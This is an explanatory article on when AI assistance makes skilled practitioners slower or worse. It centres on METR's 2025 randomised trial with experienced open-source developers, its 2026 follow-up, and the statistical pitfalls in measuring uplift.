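# When AI assistance makes skilled practitioners slower or worse

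## What counts as AI making a skilled person worse

In most experiments, people work faster or better with AI tools that draft text, write computer code, propose diagnoses or suggest replies to customers. A smaller number of experiments have found that people who were already good at the job took longer, made more mistakes, or lost some of their original ability when they used AI. Employers need to know when this happens before they give a tool to their best staff. Researchers who estimate how much AI would help someone who wants to cause harm also need to know, because AI may help experts much less or more than it helps beginners.

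Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI tool, compared with doing the same work without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, lists several competing uses of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between successive versions of a model. Although the word suggests improvement, the measured effect can be positive, zero or negative. Negative uplift means that people are slower, less accurate or produce worse work with the tool than without it.

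### Measuring uplift

Uplift is $U = E[Y \mid \text{access}] - E[Y \mid \text{no access}]$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $E$ is an average. Nobody can observe this difference for one person on one task, because someone who has done the task with the tool cannot then do it fresh without it. Researchers therefore compare groups, which works only if the groups would have performed alike without the tool.

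People who use an AI tool often would have performed differently from non-users even without it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm, which introduced a tool that suggested replies, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents who had the tool resolved 2.5 customer problems an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the first group had already been resolving 2.0 an hour before the tool arrived. When the researchers compared agents with their own earlier records and allowed for growing experience, the raw gap of 0.8 shrank to 0.30, a gain of 15%. Managers had decided who got the tool and when, so even the smaller estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else set the early agents apart. Random assignment removes the need for that assumption because, with enough people, the two groups differ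 only by chance and by the tool.

Studies also need to define "without the tool." According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, the control group in safety testing often has ordinary internet access. Its members may also use a commercial chatbot after hours, which would blur the difference between the groups.

The effect of having access to a tool also differs from the effect of using it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed a randomised trial that the Chinese retailer Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 customer-service agents. Access to an AI assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%. But agents could ignore the assistant's suggestions, and access raised use of them by only about 25 percentage points. Dividing 8.2% by 0.254 gives a reduction of about 32% for agents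 who used the tool because they were given access. This assumes that suggestions have no effect on agents who ignore them.

Whether AI makes a skilled person worse can depend on which outcome is measured. Suppose an experienced insurance assessor decides 200 claims, and a coin flip before each one determines whether the assessor may use an AI tool, with 100 claims falling in each group. Without the tool, the assessor takes 20 minutes per claim and gets 90 right. With it, the assessor takes 16 minutes per claim and gets 86 right. The tool cuts the time per claim by 20% and raises correct decisions per hour from 2.7 to about 3.2, but it also lowers accuracy by four percentage points, increasing errors from 10 to 14. Whether the tool made the assessor worse depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. Researchers who choose the outcome after seeing the data can pick one that supports the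 answer they prefer.

### Four comparisons

Uplift is the difference between a person's aided and unaided performance. People often confuse it with the difference between aided performance and the AI-alone baseline, which is what the system achieves on the same task with no person involved. If the assessor gets a better tool, one that judges 97 of 100 claims correctly by itself, and now scores 93 with its help, that is three points above the assessor's unaided score of 90 but four points below the tool's own score.

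Published experiments show roughly this pattern on average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of people working with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the two figures describe different sets of experiments, and results varied widely within each. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, covered mostly older, non-generative systems and also found a gain over people alone and a shortfall against the better performer. It called a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and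 a gain over the better performer "synergy". A shortfall against the better performer doesn't show that a tool harmed anyone, since the person may still have improved with it, as the invented assessor did.

Another comparison sets a person's later unaided performance against their earlier unaided performance. This change can be negative even when uplift is positive, or the reverse. A fall would be deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could make this comparison when the AI system crashed. During outages, agents who had worked with the tool still handled chats about 15 to 25% faster than before they first received it, and the advantage grew with months of exposure, which suggests learning. However, outages were rare, the estimates were noisy, and the speed-up appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

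The last comparison is between the benefit people believe they got and the benefit they did get. The difference, if there is one, is a perception gap. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer when allowed AI tools but believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time. People can also underestimate the benefit. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and measured a 55.8% cut in completion time, while participants estimated an average productivity gain of 35%. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video of Copilot, gave the same average estimate as those who had used it, so the figure may reflect expectation more than experience.

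### The puzzle of the ignorable tool

In most of these studies people could decline to use the tool, and that makes negative uplift odd. Let $x$ be what a person already knows, $s$ the tool's advice, $a$ the action they choose and $u$ the value of the result. Then

$$E\left[\max_a E[u \mid x, s]\right] \;\geq\; E\left[\max_a E[u \mid x]\right].$$

The left side is the value of deciding with the advice, and the right side is the value of deciding without it. The left side can never be smaller, because the person can always ignore $s$ and do what they would have done anyway. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) states that extra information never makes decisions worse on average for a Bayesian decision-maker, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

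The argument that a tool can't make people worse if they are free to ignore it rests on four assumptions. The person must judge accurately how good the advice is, want what the experimenter is measuring, and be able to ignore the advice without losing time or effort. Each task must also have no effect on the next. When someone does worse with such a tool, at least one of these assumptions is false.

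The simplest failure is a mistaken belief that the tool helps. Someone who expects to save ten minutes but loses five will reasonably keep using the tool, and experience will not correct them if they still believe it saved time. A subtler mistake is to overestimate how much of the advice is new. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is as likely as not, then sees a shadow on a scan that raises the odds to 3 to 1. Software that examined the same scan also reports 3 to 1. If it picked up the same shadow, its report adds nothing and the probability remains 75%. A doctor who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, and may operate where 75% would have meant waiting. Economists call this correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that it can leave a person worse off with advice than without.

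Real radiologists show signs of this. In 2023 Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recounts that they traced the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they neglected the overlap between the predictions and what they had already seen. The first error mostly wastes good advice, but the second can make the radiologists' judgments worse.

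People may also trade speed or quality for ease. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the best support agents may have accepted adequate AI suggestions because composing a better reply took more effort. Agents who do this perform worse by their employer's measure but may be better off by their own, so the choice isn't necessarily irrational.

People also cannot unsee advice. A proposed answer can steer what an expert looks for next, which is one route to automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output, or its silence, in place of one's own judgment. The Alibaba trial partly tests whether ignoring a tool is harmless, since about 18% of the agents with access never used the assistant. Ni and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on these agents. This is fairly convincing for speed, because the estimate was close to zero. It is less convincing for customer ratings,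 which rose by an estimated 0.039 points on a five-point scale among these agents, almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone given access, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Finally, the inequality applies to one decision at a time. A tool that helps on every task can still lower a person's performance over a year if they stop practising.

### Who counts as skilled

Studies use at least three measures of expertise, which can classify the same person differently: years of practice, a measured baseline score, and familiarity with the particular task. Every agent in the Alibaba trial had been in the job for less than a year, and the average was about four months, so its "top performers" were recent hires with high customer ratings. The developers whom Becker and colleagues recruited had spent an average of five years on the projects they were changing, but they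 would be closer to newcomers on a different project.

The choice of how to measure skill can reverse a finding. In the Copilot trial, programmers with fewer years of experience appeared to gain more (p = 0.06), but so did programmers who spent more hours a day coding. Anyone who measured skill by daily coding hours would have concluded that the tool helped skilled programmers more.

Comparing people by their baseline scores can make a tool seem to harm the best and help the worst even when it has no effect. A score is part ability and part luck, so people picked for a very good month will tend to do less well the next month, and people picked for a very bad one will tend to do better. This is called regression to the mean. Years of service avoid this problem but are a weaker measure of skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used both kinds of measure. They ranked agents on speed, problems solved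 and customer satisfaction, separately counted their months in the job, and adjusted each analysis for the other measure.

### What the early trials found

The first trials of generative AI at work used tools that are now outdated, but they set the expectations that made later results surprising. In May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and let the control group search the internet. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89% faster, so Copilot clearly sped up the work, but by an uncertain amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe similar results from other studies. Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that people finished professional writing tasks faster with ChatGPT, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4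 improved management consultants' answers on some tasks but could worsen them on tasks beyond its abilities. In all three studies, the less skilled participants gained most.

The support-agent study found the same pattern in a real workplace. Agents in the lowest fifth by skill resolved 36% more problems an hour with the tool, while those in the top fifth showed no significant change. The top fifth also solved a slightly smaller share of problems and left customers slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the finding in the version they published in 2025. Regression to the mean could explain part of these declines, and the check they report for it covers problems solved per hour, not quality. The stronger evidence is that quality also slipped among agents with more than a year in the job, who were not selected for recent good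 results.

AI probably helps skilled people less partly because a tool has less to offer someone who is already better than it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, AI improved people's performance more when the AI alone did better than the person alone. If that is the cause, better tools should help people at higher levels of skill, and the top fifth of agents in 2021 were using a tool built on GPT-3.

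Ni and colleagues reported a much larger loss among the best agents in the Alibaba trial. Customer ratings rose by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents given access and fell by 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. Access was assigned randomly, but agents were sorted into fifths using only one month of ratings. The lowest-rated agents with access went from 2.18 to 2.98 over the trial, a raw change of 0.80, which is almost exactly the effect Ni and colleagues attribute to the tool. Some of that rise would be expected anyway, and their regression adjusts for each agent and each day but doesn't include a separate before-and-after change for each fifth. A similar change in the other direction could account for some or all of the fall among the best agents. Comparing them with equally high-rated agents in the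 control group would show how much.

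## Why experienced developers took longer with AI in a 2025 trial

In July 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit institute that studies what AI systems can do, published the best-known measurement of negative uplift among experts. Some earlier trials of AI coding tools, like the Copilot trial, gave programmers a small artificial exercise. Others followed programmers at their normal work and reported gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI tools often write longer code for the same job and programmers can split one piece of work into several. METR wanted to know how long experts took to finish real work that they had defined in advance.

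### How the trial worked

The researchers looked for active contributors to popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Fifty-one developers expressed interest, and 16 were included in the results. Most had more than a decade of professional experience. On average, they had spent five years on the project they worked on in the trial and had made 1,500 saved changes to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

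Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, ideally in tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the list came first, access to AI couldn't change what counted as a task. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and barred on 110.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an "agent" that can search a project, edit files and run commands. Developers mostly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best coding models. When AI was barred, they could still use a search engine. Because AI use was optional, the trial measured the effect of having access to AI. This was fairly close to the effect of using it, since developers prompted a model about 84% of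 the time in the AI-allowed sessions that the researchers recorded and labelled.

Developers submitted each finished task to the project as a proposed change, which another developer usually reviewed. They reported the minutes they had actively spent before review and the minutes they then spent on corrections, and the task's total time was the sum of the two. The projects had strict standards, so this total included the time needed to make the work good enough to accept, and a developer couldn't appear fast by submitting poor work.

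### Why a raw gap of 34% became 19%

Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

$$S = \frac{E[T \mid \text{AI allowed}]}{E[T \mid \text{AI barred}]} - 1,$$

where $T$ is the time a task took. A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time, and +100% that AI doubled it. Dividing one group's average time by the other's gives +34%.

That figure is probably too high, because the coin flips happened to put longer tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. A difference of that size easily arises by chance (p = 0.28), but it still inflates the comparison. The researchers corrected for it with a regression:

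$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affected the time. The coefficient $\beta$ compares tasks with and without AI that developers expected to take equally long. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so access to AI could not have influenced them, and adjusting for them reduces noise without adding bias. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.172, which means tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed ($e^{0.172} - 1 \approx 0.19$).

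Becker and colleagues attribute the whole drop from 34% to 19% to the imbalance in difficulty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-ran the analysis on METR's public data and found that part of the drop comes from the wider spread of the AI-allowed times. A regression on logarithms compares geometric means, which give less weight to very long tasks than ordinary means do. For example, two tasks of 30 and 120 minutes have an ordinary mean of 75 minutes but a geometric mean of 60. The more spread out a group's times are, the further its ordinary mean rises above its geometric mean. The step from $\beta$ to $S$ assumes that the spread is the same in both groups.

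| Comparison | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric means (the typical task) | +18.8% (−0.2 to +41.6) | +23.0% (+0.8 to +50.0) |
| Ordinary means (total hours) | +24.0% (+0.4 to +53.2) | +33.7% (+8.7 to +64.4) |

*Extra time with AI allowed, from the re-analysis by Lijo, with 95% intervals that allow for the small number of developers.*

So about ten of the fifteen points come from the imbalance and the other five from the type of average used. The 19% is more useful to a developer deciding whether to use AI on an ordinary task, while the 24% is more useful to a manager paying for the hours. The 24% is also closer to $S$ as METR defined it.

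### How firm the result is

METR's own 95% interval runs from +2% to +39%. Tasks done by the same developer may resemble each other, in which case the trial contained less information than 246 unrelated tasks would, but Becker and colleagues got a similar interval when they grouped the tasks by developer. The intervals in the table are slightly wider because Lijo used a method meant for small numbers of people. It drops each developer in turn to see how much the estimate changes, and widens the margin of error because there were only 16 developers. With this method, the interval for the headline figure just includes zero.

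Whether the interval barely includes or barely excludes zero makes little practical difference. Under either method, the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a slowdown of about 40%, and they rule out the time saving of about 25% that the developers expected. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Lijo calculates that a trial like this can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% slowdown would take around 1,350 tasks and more developers. With that much noise, a trial like this would miss a true 19% slowdown about two times in five. Small trials that do find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because a modest true effect reaches significance only when chance pushes the estimate up.

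The average slowdown also doesn't show how often AI helped. Becker and colleagues estimate that 75% of the developers were slower with it. The share of tasks on which it helped is much less certain, because each developer did each task only once. From the two sets of times, Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The data are consistent with AI saving a little time on most tasks and wasting hours on a few.

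### What developers and forecasters expected

Before the coin flips, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, including the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and paid them more for better predictions. On average, the economists predicted a saving of 39% and the machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' estimates were closer than those of either group of experts, but all three groups expected AI to save time when it actually made the work take longer.

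*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates that tasks took about 56% longer than developers expected (1.19 divided by 0.76). Strictly, this holds only if the developers' forecasts of unaided time were right on average.

Developers could tell which tasks would be long. Their predicted and actual times correlated at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was barred. They also seem to have known where AI would help most. On tasks where they predicted savings of a third or more, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. But they misjudged the point at which AI would start to save time, and so used it on many tasks where it slowed them down.

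Experienced developers could take about a fifth longer with AI without noticing because task times vary so much. In a data set like this one, about a third of tasks take either more than 1.8 times or less than 0.55 times as long as predicted. A developer who spends two hours on something that should have taken 100 minutes has no reason to blame the tool rather than the bug. Even with perfect records of 15 tasks, about half of them done with AI, a developer's own estimate of the effect would have a standard error of around 30%, which is larger than the effect itself. The slowdown could be detected only by pooling all the developers' tasks.

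That explains why developers did not notice they were slower, but not why they felt faster. The software engineer Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, suggests that coding with AI takes less mental effort and lets developers do other things or let their minds wander while the model works, so time seems to pass faster. Some of the developers said that working with AI felt easier, while others noticed no difference.

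A later experiment complicates this explanation. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer-science students read short pieces of Java code, some with Google's Gemini chatbot and some without. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and the student pressed a button. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking up more attention. Students responded 11.2% more slowly with AI available, and were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, without the chatbot. Yet they rated the workload the same in both conditions, and they understood the code no better with AI, though most scored too close to the maximum for a benefit to show. If the same is true of experts, AI makes them work harder without noticing, because they have to read its answers and decide whether to trust them. The students were beginners working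 on 30 to 70 lines of code, so the study is only weak evidence about developers who know a million-line project well.

The way METR asked the question may also have contributed. Developers made their forecasts task by task, but their belief in a 20% saving comes from a single exit-survey question about the effect of AI on all their tasks. Exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after the last task. Developers answering such a broad question that late probably drew on a general impression of AI tools as well as on memory of particular tasks.

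### Where the time went

Developers recorded their screens, and METR's staff and contractors labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. The researchers excluded broken recordings, sessions where developers broke the rules, and sessions where the recording didn't match the reported time, which left 74 tasks and 84 hours to analyse.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model (about 4% of their time), and reading and cleaning up its output (about 9%). They also spent somewhat more time idle, with nothing happening on the screen. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, checking and cleaning up take about 11 minutes and waiting takes about 5. Prompting and idling bring the total to well over the 19 extra minutes, and the time saved on coding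 and searching offsets only part of it.

Much of the work that AI added produced no usable code. Developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of the model's outputs. When they rejected one, they had already spent time writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result, and they then either tried another prompt or undid the changes and wrote the code themselves. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the attempt and starting again by hand. Accepted code also took time. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of it, all of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

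These shares are less reliable than they look, because the labellers started with the shorter recordings and many developers did not record the small corrections they made after review. The labelled sample probably contains too few long tasks that went badly, which are where AI might have wasted the most time.

### The causes METR thought likely

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the remaining ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many ideas on subsets of the data, and they call this analysis speculative.

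The first likely cause is the over-optimism already described. It explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down, even though they were free not to use it, but over-optimism alone could not have slowed them.

Familiarity has the most direct support from the trial's own numbers. Before the coin flip, developers rated how often they had done each kind of task and whether they would need to look things up. The researchers then added a term to the regression that lets the effect of AI differ between two kinds of task:

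$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta_1 \text{AI}_i + \beta_2 X_i + \beta_3 (\text{AI}_i \times X_i) + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $X_i$ is 1 for a familiar task and 0 for an unfamiliar one. The effect of AI is $\beta_1$ on unfamiliar tasks and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ on familiar ones. Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and more on tasks they could do from memory. This is an effect that differs by skill, measured within the same people, so differences in talent or work habits between developers are less of a worry than when a study compares experts with beginners. But METR collected the ratings for only the second half of the tasks, and chose the cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar so that the groups would be of similar size. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate, which seems fair.

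The developers' comments fit the numbers. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said of highly specialised code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." An expert who already knows the fix gains little from an AI's draft and still has to read it. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in teaching, called the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts.

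The other three likely causes were the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliable output, and the model's lack of the developers' unwritten knowledge about the projects. One developer described a line of code that had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case. The model lacked this information, and explaining it would have been hard. Others complained that the AI made edits in the wrong place or in parts of a file unrelated to the task.

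The evidence that the AI's unreliability slowed developers is the acceptance rate and the time they spent cleaning up its code. For the effects of codebase size and unwritten knowledge about the code, METR relied on developers' comments and a comparison with earlier trials, where programmers worked on small new programs and sped up. That comparison is weak because the trials differed in many ways. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* attributes the difference between METR's result and the 56% time saving in the Copilot trial to task complexity. But the trials also differed in the programmers' familiarity with the code, the standard of quality, the tools and the pay, and two trials can't separate the effects of all these factors.

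METR also had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from several of the projects on its own. In early results, the agent could often write the core of a solution, which these developers could already do quickly, but it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A reviewer would send the work back for those problems.

### Whether the study itself caused the slowdown

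Several objections concern how the trial measured time. Developers reported their own times and knew when they had AI, but any bias in their reports should have made AI look better, because they believed it was saving them time. On the tasks that also had recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recording and 24% by the developers' reports. Some proposed changes had not been reviewed when the trial ended, so METR estimated the time for later corrections. Adding an extra hour to every such task in one group and nothing in the other changed the estimated slowdown to 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

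METR paid developers $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. But the rate was the same with and without AI, so slow work in general would not produce a difference between the groups. METR rejected bonuses for finished tasks because developers might have cut corners or split up tasks to earn more.

Developers failed to finish 13 tasks they had committed to, split almost evenly between the AI-allowed and AI-barred groups, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task was too hard. If they had dropped hard tasks mainly when AI was barred, the remaining AI-allowed tasks would have been harder, which would explain part of the measured slowdown. But developers told METR that access to AI had not influenced what they dropped, and the slowdown was 21% among those who finished everything they had committed to. The order of work is harder to check. Developers chose it after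 tasks were randomly assigned, so they could have saved the AI-allowed tasks for when they were tired, though none reported doing so.

The most common objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Most had spent tens or hundreds of hours with chatbots, but 56% had never used Cursor. The programmer and blogger Willison argued that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that the trial tested people who were still at the start of it. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, replied that earlier trials had found speed-ups among programmers with no more practice. That reply is only partly convincing, because Copilot in 2022 completed code as people typed, which takes less learning than directing an agent through a large project.

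Developers in the trial who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Developers showed no sign of improving over their first 50 hours of use. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, and many readers took this as proof that practice helps. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including both developers brings the estimated speedup for heavy users to about zero. The trial's data rule out a slowdown that a few dozen hours of practice would fix, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of hundreds of hours.

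Rush also raised the problem that practice with AI can distort a trial's results. If long use of AI causes deskilling, people will be slower without it, so a trial will show a larger benefit from AI even if they are no faster with it than before.

Some developers may have used AI more than they otherwise would because they were in a study of it, and several said so. Developers who said they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible had larger estimated slowdowns than those who said they used it as normal, but the difference was too uncertain for METR to draw a conclusion. If overuse did contribute, simply having AI available in early 2025 would have slowed developers less than the trial measured.

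Developers may also have taken longer because AI made it easy to do more, such as adding extra tests or tidying nearby code. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and AI-written code tends to be wordy. On the other hand, developers who said AI had widened their tasks slowed down less than those who said it hadn't. Both pieces of evidence are weak, and METR left the question open.

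The trial also left open whether developers chose comfort over speed. Afterward, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed fully explains this. But the developers said they had been faster with AI, so if they were making this trade, they didn't know how much speed they were giving up.

The trial's participants, tasks and models limit how far its result applies. Developers who depend on AI may have declined to join a trial that barred it from half their tasks, and those who joined mostly submitted short, well-defined tasks. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down most programmers, and they expected it to help on new projects or unfamiliar code. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus came out. METR began a second trial that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity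 Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that its raw results suggested a speed-up but were unreliable because too many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI.

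## Why repeating the developer trial with newer tools gave unclear answers

By August 2025, when METR began its second trial, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task from a written instruction. METR (2026) gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new. It kept the first trial's design but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

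The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

The change since the first trial is more convincing. If the two estimates were independent, the move from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time would be about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance usually produces. But the second estimate includes only ten of the original 16 developers, all of whom were still willing to do half their tasks without AI.

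The new developers gained surprisingly little. Some of them worked on smaller, newer and less mature projects, where AI should help more if METR's explanations for the original slowdown are right. But the two groups' intervals overlap so much that there may be no real difference between them.

Becker and colleagues believe AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) likewise attributes "material acceleration" to the newer models.

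### Missing developers and missing tasks

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. The pay cut probably made both problems worse, although METR thinks the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

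Withheld tasks can hide much of a real benefit. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time on 40 of them and save 5% on the other 60, for a total saving of 23 hours, or 23%. Now suppose the developers withhold 30 of the 40 tasks that AI would halve. The trial is left with 70 tasks, on which AI would save eight hours, or about 11%. In general,

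$$\text{measured saving} = \frac{p(1-w)\,g_H + (1-p)\,g_L}{1 - pw},$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks with a high saving $g_H$, $w$ is the fraction of those that developers withhold, and $g_L$ is the saving on the rest. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after developers have chosen what to submit. The trial still gives a fair estimate for the 70 tasks in it, but those tasks no longer represent the developers' work.

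The distortion can grow as tools improve. If a better tool cut the 40 tasks to six minutes each, the true saving would rise to 39%. If developers then kept all of those tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do any by hand, the measured saving would fall to 5%. Researchers who repeated the trial every year could wrongly conclude that AI was becoming less useful.

Losing developers has the same effect if those who expect most from AI also gain most from it, but neither trial shows that they do. There is better evidence of this pattern across tasks. In the first trial, AI did better on the tasks where developers expected it to help more, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), found a similar pattern in the second. METR's view that its estimate is probably a lower bound is therefore reasonable, but the missing tasks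 support it more strongly than the missing developers do.

### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. When developers give up on tasks in only one group, the groups are no longer comparable. Withholding is a different problem because it removes tasks before random assignment and so affects both groups alike.

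Unfinished tasks probably also make AI look less helpful. Suppose each group has nine one-hour tasks and one ten-hour task, and AI cuts the time on every task by 20%. If developers abandon the ten-hour task only when they can't use AI, the average unaided time falls from 1.9 hours to 1 hour. The average with AI is 1.52 hours, so AI appears to increase the average time by 52%. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would remove much of this error, but not the part from tasks they found to be hard only after starting.

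Agents also made time harder to measure, and the resulting errors can push the estimate either way. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and some told METR it was hard to say how long each task had taken. For example, a developer might set three agents to work on three tasks and finish them all in 90 minutes, when each would have taken an hour by hand. Recording 90 minutes for every task makes AI look 50% slower, while dividing the 90 minutes equally makes it look twice as fast. Counting only the minutes spent typing and reading makes AI look faster still, but leaves out the effort of switching between tasks.

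Some developers said the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed depending on whether they had AI, so the recorded times weren't always for comparable work. This could also bias the result in either direction.

Some developers also took on different kinds of tasks because they had agents, which can make AI look more valuable than it is. If someone attempts a task only because AI has made it quick, the time saving may be large even if the task is worth little.

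### Saving time and producing more value

When people change what they work on, the benefit of AI depends on which tasks researchers count. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes.

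The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The increase in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, for instance, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The old day's figure is generally the lowest and the new day's the highest when people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. The first METR trial gives reason to doubt that they know this. The range also widens quickly as AI improves. If AI cuts each code change from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% for the old day's work, 124% for value and 200% for the new day's work.

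METR used this distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR reported that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

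METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Developers in the first trial had overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that error, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. The researchers could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may over-represent people with strong views about AI.

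Respondents put their gain from AI in March 2025 at 1.3 times. At that time, the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI while believing it made them faster. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their figure could still be right, but the developers' mistake shows that a confident report of a gain is weak evidence that the gain is real.

### Alternatives to the original design

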